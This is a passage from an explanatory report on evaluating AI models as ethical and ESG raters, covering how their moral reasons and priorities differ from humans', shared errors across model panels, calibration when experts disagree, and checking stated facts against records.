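| Main reason for a verdict on an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Main reason in justice scenarios | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The values in the last column, which includes the smaller models, are only a little lower than those in the first. People often have different reasons for the same verdict, so a low overlap between a human's reasons and a model's isn't alarming in itself. The leading models stand out more for how closely their reasons match each other's.

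The models' reasons differed from the humans' in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. In one scenario, a driver asked about paying cash at a toll booth replies that there is no need because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on the toll, but all seven models called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, humans most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping less often than the humans did.

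Machidon and colleagues call this moral overreach. That may be too strong, because the driver's excuse is irrelevant and also describes something wrong, and raters could choose only one main reason. The models may simply have read the form differently. The five annotators also had similar Central European backgrounds, and other people might have chosen differently.

But the difference could matter in new cases. If the driver had borrowed the car, the annotators would presumably still reject the excuse, but a rater who objected only to the theft might accept it.

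The models' stated reasons don't establish that the theft drove their verdicts. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any verdict, and the justification needn't describe how the model reached it. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the reasons as part of the models' output, not as evidence of what caused their verdicts. To find out whether the theft mattered, a tester would have to remove it from the scenario and see whether the verdict changed.

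### How much importance models give to the environment

Models can also recognise the same issues as people but rate their importance differently. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* gave ten models a survey that professional fund managers had already answered. It asked how much each of eight environmental and social issues matters to a company's long-term value, on a scale from 0 to 4. The managers' ratings averaged 2.29 and the models' 2.84. The gap was wider for greenhouse gas emissions (2.50 and 3.41) and almost disappeared for the treatment of suppliers (2.31 and 2.36).

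This is mainly a difference in weight. Raising all eight ratings equally would have left the models with the same priorities as the managers, but the models rated emissions 0.57 above their own average, compared with only 0.21 for the managers. An AI that rated companies by these priorities would give emissions more weight in the grade, even if it scored each mine's emissions exactly as a human analyst did.

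Another question in the study was closer to ethics than the one about financial importance. When asked for the main reason to invest in ESG portfolios, the models chose "it's the right thing to do" in 61% of answers, compared with 24% for private investors.

The models' answers were also much more uniform. All ten reported high concern about climate change, while only 49% of the private investors did. But their preference for environmental and social issues may be weakening in newer models. Fund managers and models also ranked six things that determine a company's value, with 1 as the most important. Fund managers ranked environmental and social performance 5.0 on average, while GPT-3.5 ranked it 4.1 and GPT-5 ranked it 5.2, so GPT-5 gave it slightly less importance than the managers did. The researchers had told the models to answer as investors. When they dropped this instruction for the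 ChatGPT models, the preference became stronger.

Human ratings may not stay independent of AI either. The same researchers examined more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts and found that analysts who started using language models became more favourable to companies with high ESG scores. The evidence is indirect because the study relies on software to recognise AI-written text, and the analysts may have changed for other reasons. But if language models are influencing ESG analysts in the same way, an AI that matches their ratings is partly matching the output of another AI.

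### Scoring what companies publish

Other studies test AI on company reports. An early one, *The AI Annotator* (2025), used sustainability reports from 18 European football clubs. Three researchers scored each report on 11 subjects, such as waste and clean energy, then discussed their scores to agree on a final one. GPT-4o matched the agreed score exactly 56% of the time, and two other models did so 34% and 39% of the time. Newer models have since superseded all three. The 56% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often one researcher working alone would have given the agreed score.

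Newer systems do well on questions with definite answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, built an AI agent that correctly answered 84% of a set of ESG questions with verified answers. It also wrote full ESG reports, which have no single right answer. AI models and human experts both judged the reports, and their judgments correlated at 0.55. One set of judgments therefore explains only about 30% of the variation in the other, though Zhao and colleagues call the correlation robust.

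Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, tested more recent models on extracts from ten Japanese companies' reports. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each gave scores from 1 to 5 for how clearly a company set numerical emissions targets, how well it tracked its progress, and how far it followed outside standards. The average weighted kappa between models was 0.65 for outside standards, which are easy to spot in a text, but only 0.36 for targets and 0.30 for tracking.

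The models agreed more on how the companies ranked (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.73) than on the scores themselves. One reason is that DeepSeek's scores were about 0.4 points higher than the others'. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, averaging 4.35, which tends to lower kappa.

GPT-5.5 was the only model that used extended reasoning before answering. Its scores differed from the other models' by 0.38 points on average, and Kokubu concludes that the extra reasoning didn't materially improve the results. But the study had no human scores or other reference, so it can show only that the scores were similar. The models also judged only the text, so a company that invented its progress figures could have received high scores from all four.

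Companies can also use AI to make their reports look better. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, studied this with GPT-4o-mini and European companies' answers to questions about their emissions targets. CDP, the environmental rater that collects these answers, puts the companies it considers leaders on an "A-List". The AI scored each answer from 1 to 5. It also compared each answer with 24 others and recorded how often that answer won.

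Chuang and colleagues then had the same model rewrite answers from 100 companies outside the A-List to sound greener. The table shows the distance between these companies' results and the A-List's, where 0 means the two groups are indistinguishable.

| Version of the answers | Scores from 1 to 5 | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Same length, no invented achievements allowed | 0.11 | 0.18 |
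| Any length, no invented achievements allowed | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| No limits | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is more robust than scoring, and it did keep the groups further apart. But both methods lost about the same amount of separation, and pairwise comparison kept more only because it started with more. That initial difference may be partly an artefact, because win rates spread companies over the whole scale while scores bunch around 3 and 4. On a measure that ignores this spacing, the two methods separated the original groups about equally well.

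When there were no limits on rewriting, the rewritten answers included false achievements, such as a 10% cut in refrigerant use that the company had never reported. An AI that reads only the answer can't detect these false claims, whichever method it uses.

### Leniency, harshness and the rater effect

An AI may also have general rating habits, apart from its priorities. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. It gave 61% of them the middle grade, "meets expectations", and only 0.4% a lower one. Managers often rate their staff similarly. When the researchers told the model to place each executive in a fifth of the group, it put only 0.2% in the bottom fifth, and only 0.8% when it rated five executives at a time.

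This leniency largely disappeared when the model had clear evidence. In another test, it rated online workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. Given how many images each worker got right on one page and how well workers did in general, it put 22% of them in the bottom fifth. It was more accurate than human supervisors with the same information. The supervisors raised their ratings by about 10 points out of 100 when a worker's pay depended on them, but the model's ratings didn't change.

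Rating a company's ethics is usually more like rating a chief executive than counting correct answers. The instructions gave the model only a name, a company and a year for each executive, and it might have rated them less leniently with evidence about their work. But better evidence about a mine's emissions won't determine how many tonnes are too many, and the model could still give the middle grade.

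Not all models are lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 11 were harsher than the human graders. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a tester who looked only at correlations would have thought the models nearly interchangeable.

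Updates can also change how harshly a model grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If an ESG agency switched models like this without checking, all the companies it rates might seem to have become worse at once. Adjusting each model's scores to match a sample of human-graded essays removed most of this offset, but the models still disagreed about individual essays.

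Rilke and Sliwka asked for a single grade, so their study can't show whether the model has the rater effect called halo. Sunkavalli could test for halo because each essay received five marks. A model's marks for the same essay still tended to rise and fall together after adjusting for the essay's overall quality and the model's harshness.

Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that this effect might be stronger in AI than in trained human graders, but the two groups had marked different essays under different rules. When both groups marked the same essays under the same rules, no model showed a stronger effect than the more susceptible of the two human graders. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

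Asking for each mark separately reduced the typical effect from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper models. This is encouraging for developers who want an AI to score each category of a company's conduct separately, though the result for essay marks may not apply to company ratings.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) studied a different halo effect, the influence of an expert witness's prestige on ratings of how likely a death sentence should be. Prestige shifted human ratings by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale and the models' ratings by 0.1 to 0.6 points. But the models' ratings varied between 3 and 9, which is a much bigger problem for anyone who plans to rely on a single answer.

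### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

The three leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 91% of scenarios, slightly more often than the human annotators did. But developers train these models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so they may also share mistakes. So a tester who uses other AI models as the reference when human experts conflict can't assume that a verdict is right because the models agree on it.

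One can measure this on questions with known answers by recording each model's mistakes and checking how closely they correlate. If *k* models have mistakes with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* - 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 (1 / 0.39). The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8.

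The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on about 91% of them. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Across Kohli's tests, better ways of combining the votes, such as the Dawid-Skene model, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared mistakes.

Kohli counts an answer as a mistake if it differs from the majority answer of 100 human annotators, who were divided on many of the items. Some of the mistakes the models share may therefore be readings that a minority of people also hold. The figures then reflect less badly on the models, but the models' agreement is still weak evidence, because nine models that share a reading don't provide nine separate reasons to accept it.

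More capable models may be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. On safety comparisons, which are closer to ethical rating, they were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60.

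Leading models from different companies shared mistakes about as much (0.42) as those from the same company (0.40). They shared mistakes much less with small open models (0.07), so mixing the two kinds gave a panel more independent votes, and therefore more separate information. But it didn't always make the panel more accurate. The majority vote of 11 mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

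Similar training is a plausible cause of the shared mistakes, but Hossain and colleagues didn't establish it. When they trained three small models further with the same method, the correlation between the models' mistakes fell slightly. Adjusting for how difficult the items were for the small models made little difference to the correlation between the leading models' mistakes.

A tester often can't measure shared mistakes in ethical ratings, because there is no answer key. The ten models that all reported high concern about climate change could be right to be concerned, or they could have learned from the same articles. Their agreement doesn't help decide between these explanations.

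### Pooling models' moral judgments

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, nevertheless tried to build a reference from several models. They used summaries of 42,501 personal dilemmas posted on Reddit. Each model scored how acceptable the conduct was from 0 to 1 under each of five moral theories or standards, such as justice and utilitarianism.

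Their method extends the Dawid-Skene model from verdicts to scores. It assumes that the conduct is either acceptable or not under each theory, and estimates what scores each model typically gives in the two cases. A model counts for more if its scores differ widely between the two cases and vary little within each.

The weights limit the influence of a rater that answers at random. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that scored every dilemma either 0 or 1 by chance. In a plain average, the fake model agreed with the result more than any real model did, because its extreme scores shifted the average more than the real models' moderate ones. With the weights, it had little effect on the result.

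Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for a reference, not the truth, and that a model can differ from the consensus without being wrong. But the calculation, like the Dawid-Skene model, can treat a model as unreliable because it applies a different standard. GPT-4o-mini agreed most with the consensus under four of the five theories, but it had also written the summaries that all the models read. This may have given it an advantage if the summaries emphasised what it treats as important.

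They also adjusted Llama 2 13B, the model that agreed least with the consensus, to bring it closer. Its agreement on duty-based ethics rose from 38 to 59, on a scale where 100 is complete agreement. Yuan and colleagues take such improvements as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. This doesn't follow, because a model can learn to imitate any consistent pattern, including a prejudice that the other models share.

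When Yuan and colleagues pooled four Llama models, the same adjustment slightly reduced the weakest model's agreement with the group. They see this as a strength, since the method doesn't produce a consensus where none exists. Such a drop is a useful warning for a tester, but a successful adjustment shows only that the models share a pattern.

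## What calibration means when there is no agreed answer

An AI rater can report 60% confidence that the mining company deserves a pass instead of choosing between "pass" and "fail". This seems more honest when experts disagree, but a tester still has to check the 60%, usually by comparing it with correct answers.

### Calibration and its error measure

Calibration is how closely stated confidence in claims matches how often those claims turn out to be true. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated.

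A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster who always claims to be certain and is right on 95% of days is accurate but overconfident.

People who run rating panels use "calibration" in a different sense, which concerns agreement rather than confidence. They calibrate raters by having them practise together until they all use the scale the same way, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did for 90 minutes.

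The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group × |accuracy - average confidence|)

For example, an AI rates 100 companies. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by 8 percentage points on average.

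The formula requires knowing which verdicts were right. For ethical ratings, testers usually take the majority label as the right answer.

### The case against calibrating to a majority vote

Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that measuring calibration against the majority label gives the wrong result when people are divided. Suppose analysts split 60 to 40 on every company, and an AI always gives 60% to the verdict most of them prefer. The AI matches the analysts' split exactly. But measured against the majority label, it is 100% accurate and only 60% confident, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 and it counts as badly underconfident.

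*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a model is 100% confident in a majority verdict that 40% of people reject. The model's calibration error is zero, although it has missed the disagreement completely.

Baan and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like those in Kohli's test, each labelled by 100 people. A predictor that gave the actual share of people who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task. Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a standard correction that adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This cut its ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities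 and the people's shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and its probabilities almost exactly matched those shares on fewer items than before.

An AI that knows that 60% of analysts would pass a company should be certain that the majority would pass it. The 60% is the share of analysts, so a tester who scores it as the AI's confidence about the majority has misread it, and the formula isn't really at fault. The tester therefore has to settle what the AI is supposed to be confident about before measuring calibration.

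### What 60% confidence could refer to

| What the AI gives a 60% chance or share | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The share of a stated population that would pass the company | Verdicts on the same company from many members of that population |
| The chance that a named analyst, or a member of a named group, would pass it | Verdicts from that analyst or group on many companies |
| The chance that an analyst would pass it after learning more or thinking longer | Giving analysts the facts and the time, then asking them again |
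| The chance that the company really deserves a pass | Nothing directly |

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that learn from divided ratings, treats predicting the share of the population that gives each rating and predicting a particular rater's answers as separate tasks. In the example of ten analysts, six of whom ignore lobbying, an AI could correctly give 60% for every disputed company without knowing which analysts make up the 60%. Getting from individual predictions to shares is easier, because the predictions can be added up. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models that were given some examples predicted individual raters' labels well, and combining these predictions gave competitive estimates of the shares.

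A tester can check predictions of what analysts would conclude after reflection by recording the predictions, then showing the analysts new evidence, such as a mine's lobbying disclosures, and letting them argue. The predictions are only as definite as the description of this procedure, because the result may depend on how long the analysts have and which arguments they hear first. Order affects even philosophers' verdicts. Nobody can observe what analysts would think if they had all the facts and unlimited time.

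### Measuring the distance between two splits

For predicted shares, Baan and colleagues recommend the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If people split 60 to 40 and the AI predicts 75 to 25, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the AI predicts only verdicts that nobody gives. Some studies don't halve the sum and call the result the Manhattan distance.

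KL divergence, which Guerdan and colleagues used to choose AI judges, can penalize an AI heavily for ruling out a minority view. When calculated from the human shares to the AI's, it grows without limit as the AI's probability for a verdict some people give approaches zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that stays between 0 and 1.

Other studies compare entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. This helps show whether an AI identifies contested items, but it ignores which verdict is ahead. A predicted split of 40 to 60 has the same entropy as a human split of 60 to 40.

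The AI's probability should be compared with the share of analysts who pass each company, one company at a time. Suppose every analyst passes the same 60 companies and fails the same 40, and an AI gives all 100 a 60% chance of a pass. If one analyst picked at random judges each company, 60 of them pass, so the AI's ECE is zero. Yet its predictions don't reflect the analysts' complete agreement, and they differ from the actual shares by an average of 0.48.

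### How many ratings this takes

Estimating how people split on a single item takes a lot of ratings. If a share *p* of the population would pass a company and *n* randomly chosen people rate it, the standard error of the estimated share is the square root of *p*(1 - *p*)/*n*. For a true share of 60%:

| Raters per item | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points |
| 20 | 11 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
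| 400 | 2 points |

If three of five analysts pass the mine, the share of all analysts who would pass it could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%. If 60 of 100 pass it, the plausible range is about 50% to 70%.

Small panels also make a good AI look bad. An AI that correctly gave 60% for every company would seem wrong by an average of 17 points if the tester compared it with panels of five, and by 4 points with panels of 100. A tester should work out this minimum error before deciding that an AI predicts people poorly.

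ESG ratings are a partial exception. If an investor only wants to know how six particular agencies split, those six are the whole population, so "four out of six" has no sampling error. But that result can't be generalised to other competent analysts.

### Recalibrating with one rating per item

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the majority label with the label of one rater picked at random. By this standard, an AI that gives an answer 60% confidence when raters split 60 to 40 in its favor is perfectly calibrated. Correcting an AI's average overconfidence takes far fewer ratings than measuring the split on every item.

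Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Testers normally choose the temperature that best fits the majority labels. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this temperature is too low. Majority labels record every contested item as if all the raters had agreed, so fitting to them rewards high confidence.

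In one example with artificial data, people divide 70 to 30 on one group of items. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) measured against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against random raters from 6.3% to 9.6%. A tester who looked only at the ECE against majority labels would have thought that the correction had worked.

The remedy is to choose the temperature that best fits the individual ratings. The table shows the ECE against random raters for one model on each of four datasets.

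| Items | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to all ratings | Fitted to one random rating per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 18.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Tao and colleagues tried a more flexible correction with many parameters. When they fitted it to majority labels, its expected calibration error on the sentence pairs was 11.6%, worse than plain temperature scaling. Fitting the same correction to all the ratings reduced the error to 2.6%, so the choice of target mattered more than the method.

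Another version, for testers who have only majority labels, treats each label as slightly uncertain and sets the amount of uncertainty from the model's average confidence. This reduced the error to 4.2% on the sentence pairs, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for one skin lesion model, because that model's uncertainty predicted people's disagreement poorly.

Temperature scaling needs only one rating per item because it estimates a single number from hundreds or thousands of items, so the effect of who happened to rate each item mostly averages out. A single rating doesn't show how people divide on that item. The rater has to be picked at random for each item. If the same strict analyst rated every company, the AI would become calibrated to that analyst.

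The evidence is strongest for the photographs and sentence pairs, which real people rated. For the skin lesions, Tao and colleagues simulated the doctors' ratings, and the simulated disagreement depended only on the diagnosis, not on how hard the picture was to read. None of the four datasets is about ethics, but the argument about majority labels should apply to any divided panel.

### Withholding a verdict or giving several

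Two older methods let an AI avoid giving a single verdict on contested items. One, *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), adds a second model that estimates how a crowd would split, and gives no verdict if the main model's probabilities are too far from that estimate. Most versions also withhold a verdict more readily when the main model's probabilities are evenly spread, because otherwise the system would answer whenever the model and the crowd were equally divided.

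On 312 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, one version of the method could answer 36% of the items with 90% accuracy. A simpler rule, which withheld the verdict whenever confidence was low, could answer only 8% at that accuracy. For hate speech, where each comment had at most five ratings, the method did no better than the simpler rule on the main test, but it did better on comments from other collections. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the method needs either a small set of items with about 100 ratings each, or individual raters who have labelled more than 2,000 items.

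Withholding a verdict makes sense if a person will then decide the case. Otherwise, an investor who asks about the disputed mine gets no answer, even though the system has already estimated how people would divide over it. That estimate is probably what the investor most wants to know.

Conformal prediction gives a set of verdicts instead. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. Collect items that experts have labelled and that the model hasn't seen in training.
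2. For each item, record the probability that the model gave to the expert's label.
3. Find the threshold that, say, 90% of these probabilities reach.
4. For a new item, output every verdict whose probability reaches the threshold.

If the new items are like the old ones, the set will contain the expert's label about 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger.

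Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested this on 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions, where dermatologists often disagreed about the diagnosis. When they set the threshold using only the top-voted diagnosis and aimed for 73% coverage, the sets covered 62% of expert opinion on average. They then set the threshold using ten labels per case, drawn in proportion to the experts' support for each condition. Coverage rose to 73%, but the average set grew from 2.7 conditions to 4.6.

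This version performs better in practice than its mathematical guarantee requires. Using several labels per case doubles the maximum error rate allowed by the proof from 27% to 54%, so the guaranteed coverage is only 46%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a different calculation that restores the full guarantee.

An AI that grades companies from AAA to CCC could use this method to report "A or BBB". Even with only two possible verdicts, reporting "pass or fail" distinguishes a disputed company from one that nearly everyone passes. The guarantee holds only on average across all companies, so the sets could cover all of expert opinion on the easy companies and only half of it on the contested ones.

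### How well language models predict disagreement

These methods work better if the AI already has some idea of which items will divide people. Ni and colleagues tested this on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They found that asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label worked much better than asking it for a verdict many times and counting the answers.

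Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason through problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons. The researchers read a sample of cases where the two kinds of model made different predictions and found that the reasoning models' predictions usually rested on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Small models trained on thousands of human ratings beat the best large model on most of the datasets. The large models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

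In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments. The correlation between how divided people were and how much a model's answers varied was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on ratings of such comments. The low figures may slightly understate the language models' performance. Each comment had only three to five human raters, which made the measure of human disagreement noisy, and the study used the repeated sampling that Ni and colleagues found inferior.

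Results for moral questions are similar. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human judgments, and the researchers asked ten models for the same number. The share of judgments that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel that mixed all the models.

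The models did well when people nearly all agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap for GPT models was about 34 points, because they usually settled on one verdict, most often "acceptable". Someone who answered "50%" every time would have had almost no error on those dilemmas. The study used repeated sampling to measure the models' own judgments, and they might have done better if asked to estimate what people think. The models read rewritten versions of the posts, whereas people had judged the originals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also reports that models deciding which patient should receive a kidney were close to people in clear cases and far from them in contested ones.

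Disagreement between models may be a more useful warning that people will disagree than variation in one model's answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models labelled texts from 14 political science studies, and they disagreed more on the texts that divided the human coders. A tester with a limited budget could send the texts that models disagree on to people first. But since leading models share many of their mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that people would agree.

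### Confidence in the moral claim itself

None of this tests whether 60% is the right confidence level for the claim that the mining company deserves a pass. A forecaster can check a prediction against the weather, and a tester can check a prediction about how analysts are split by asking them. No comparable observation can check the moral claim, even when everyone accepts the same facts.

Testing an AI on moral claims that nobody disputes doesn't show whether its confidence is reasonable on disputed ones, because an AI that is rightly sure torture is wrong may still be far too confident in its view of lobbying. A tester can also check whether an AI's confidence in a claim and in its denial add up to 100%, but an AI that divides its confidence 60 to 40 and one that divides it 5 to 95 would both pass.

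Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty mostly treat such confidence as a credence, a degree of belief like one about the weather. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that, when moral theories' values are comparable, people should weight each theory's verdict by their credence in it. An investor might have 70% credence in a view on which buying the mine's shares is slightly good (+1) and 30% in one on which it is seriously wrong (-10). The expected value is 0.7 × 1 - 0.3 × 10 = -2.3, so the investor shouldn't buy. This method shows how to use credences but doesn't provide a way to check them.

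Another common account defines credence through betting. Someone with 60% credence in rain would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A ticket that pays a dollar if lobbying is wrong is harder to price, because nobody can establish when it should pay out.

What the 60% means also depends on what moral claims are. A moral realist would read it as confidence about a fact, and a relativist as confidence about what some framework implies, which people who know the framework well can partly check. A follower of Mackie's error theory should have almost no confidence that anything is wrong. Emotivists have the hardest time explaining the number, because they take moral judgments to express feelings. Michael Smith argued in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002) that people can be more or less sure that something is wrong and also think it more or less serious,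 and that the strength of a desire can't represent both.

### Opinion and what is right

The objection that matching the Moral Machine data means matching only opinions also applies to predicted shares. An AI could predict perfectly that 60% of fund managers and 10% of the villagers downstream would judge the mine acceptable, and we still wouldn't know whether the mine is run decently. The answer can therefore depend on which population is chosen, and that choice raises the same questions as choosing raters for a panel. For instance, everyone in Russo and colleagues' data was a Reddit user who had chosen to comment on strangers' quarrels.

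This is a decisive objection to treating a predicted share as the probability that a company deserves a pass, but it isn't a good reason to avoid reporting the share itself. The share tells an investor more than a bare "pass", and the prediction can be tested.

An accurate report that experts disagree can still mislead. Suppose 40% of analysts fail a mine in an ethical review because they misread the emissions table. An investor who is told only that analysts are divided will wrongly conclude that the mine is ethically controversial. Testers should correct such errors before they measure the split, and the AI should say whose judgments it is reporting and give the main reason they disagree. Under those conditions, the case for reporting disagreement seems stronger than the case against it, especially since the usual alternative is a majority verdict, which is also opinion, though readers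 may not recognize it as such.

### Two states behind one number

If an AI reports only "60% pass", a user can't tell whether it is sure that analysts are split 60 to 40, is unsure which verdict is right, or has little idea what analysts think and is giving its best guess. How analysts are split and which side is right are separate questions. An AI could be certain that 60% of analysts would pass the mine and also be 95% confident that the other 40% are right.

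Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, offers a way to separate real disagreement among people from an AI's uncertainty about how much they disagree. The method treats the AI's prediction as equivalent to some number of human ratings, and estimates that number from existing ratings. For example, if a 60% prediction that a company passes is equivalent to five ratings, it counts as three passes and two fails. If two analysts then rate the company and both fail it, the estimate becomes 3 out of 7, or 43%.

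If 100 analysts had rated it and split 60 to 40, the estimate would have stayed at 60%, but it would have rested on the equivalent of 105 ratings instead of five. Those ratings would have removed most of the AI's ignorance about how analysts divide, but the division itself would remain however many analysts the tester asked. A measure of uncertainty based on the 60% alone would have stayed the same.

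Asking the AI how confident it is doesn't reliably distinguish these states. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 simulated three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the descriptions contained no useful information, its predictions were off by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When they contained nearly complete information, its predictions were off by 0.007, and its average stated confidence was 15.

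Lail also used the method on ChaosNLI to choose which 10% of items to send for more human ratings. Choosing the items on which the AI seemed to have the least information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest ratings did almost as well, so on these data most of the benefit came from keeping count of the ratings.

Lail measures ignorance of what people think. More ratings can reduce that ignorance, but they can't show which side of a dispute over values is right. An AI rater should therefore report the estimated share of a named population that holds a view separately from how much evidence supports that estimate. If it also reports its confidence in the moral claim, it should say that no set of ratings has tested that number.

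## Evidence of validity that does not need agreed verdicts

The sceptic's second premise is that expert judgment is the only reference for ethical ratings. No observation settles whether the mining company deserves a pass, so the premise seems plausible if an AI outputs only a verdict. But a rater also makes factual claims, applies some standard to many companies and gives scores that rise and fall together. A tester can examine all of these without knowing which verdicts are right.

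### Checking facts against records

Suppose an AI gives a mine a failing ethical grade. It says that the mine released 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, that a court fined the mining company twice for polluting a river, and that this is unacceptable for a mine of that size. The tester can check the emissions and the fines against public records, so people can only argue about whether they are unacceptable.

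Checking an AI's factual claims against emissions data takes some work. In *The Price of Greenwashing*, Bose and Bouraoui (2026) added up, by parent company, the emissions that individual US facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency for 2020 to 2023. Company names in the emissions register often differ from those in financial filings, so they used software to match the obvious pairs and a language model to match the doubtful ones. A wrong match would assign one company's emissions to another, so an AI that contradicts the combined data isn't always mistaken.

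Testers should use the recorded emissions, not the "baseline" that Bose and Bouraoui predict from a company's size, spending and profits. A company that reports less than the baseline may be hiding emissions, or it may just be cleaner than others of its size.

The tester should also check what the AI leaves out, by starting from the records and counting how many appear in its answer. An AI can get 19 of 20 claims about a company right and still mention only one of four court rulings against it. Records have gaps too, since a mine in a country that never fines polluters will have no fines on record, even if it pollutes.

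An AI with the right facts can still draw the wrong conclusions from them, so a rater could state every figure about the mine correctly and still reach a verdict unrelated to those figures. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes tests of up to 33 models by UNESCO and University College London. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. When asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about what guessing would give.

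### Coherence

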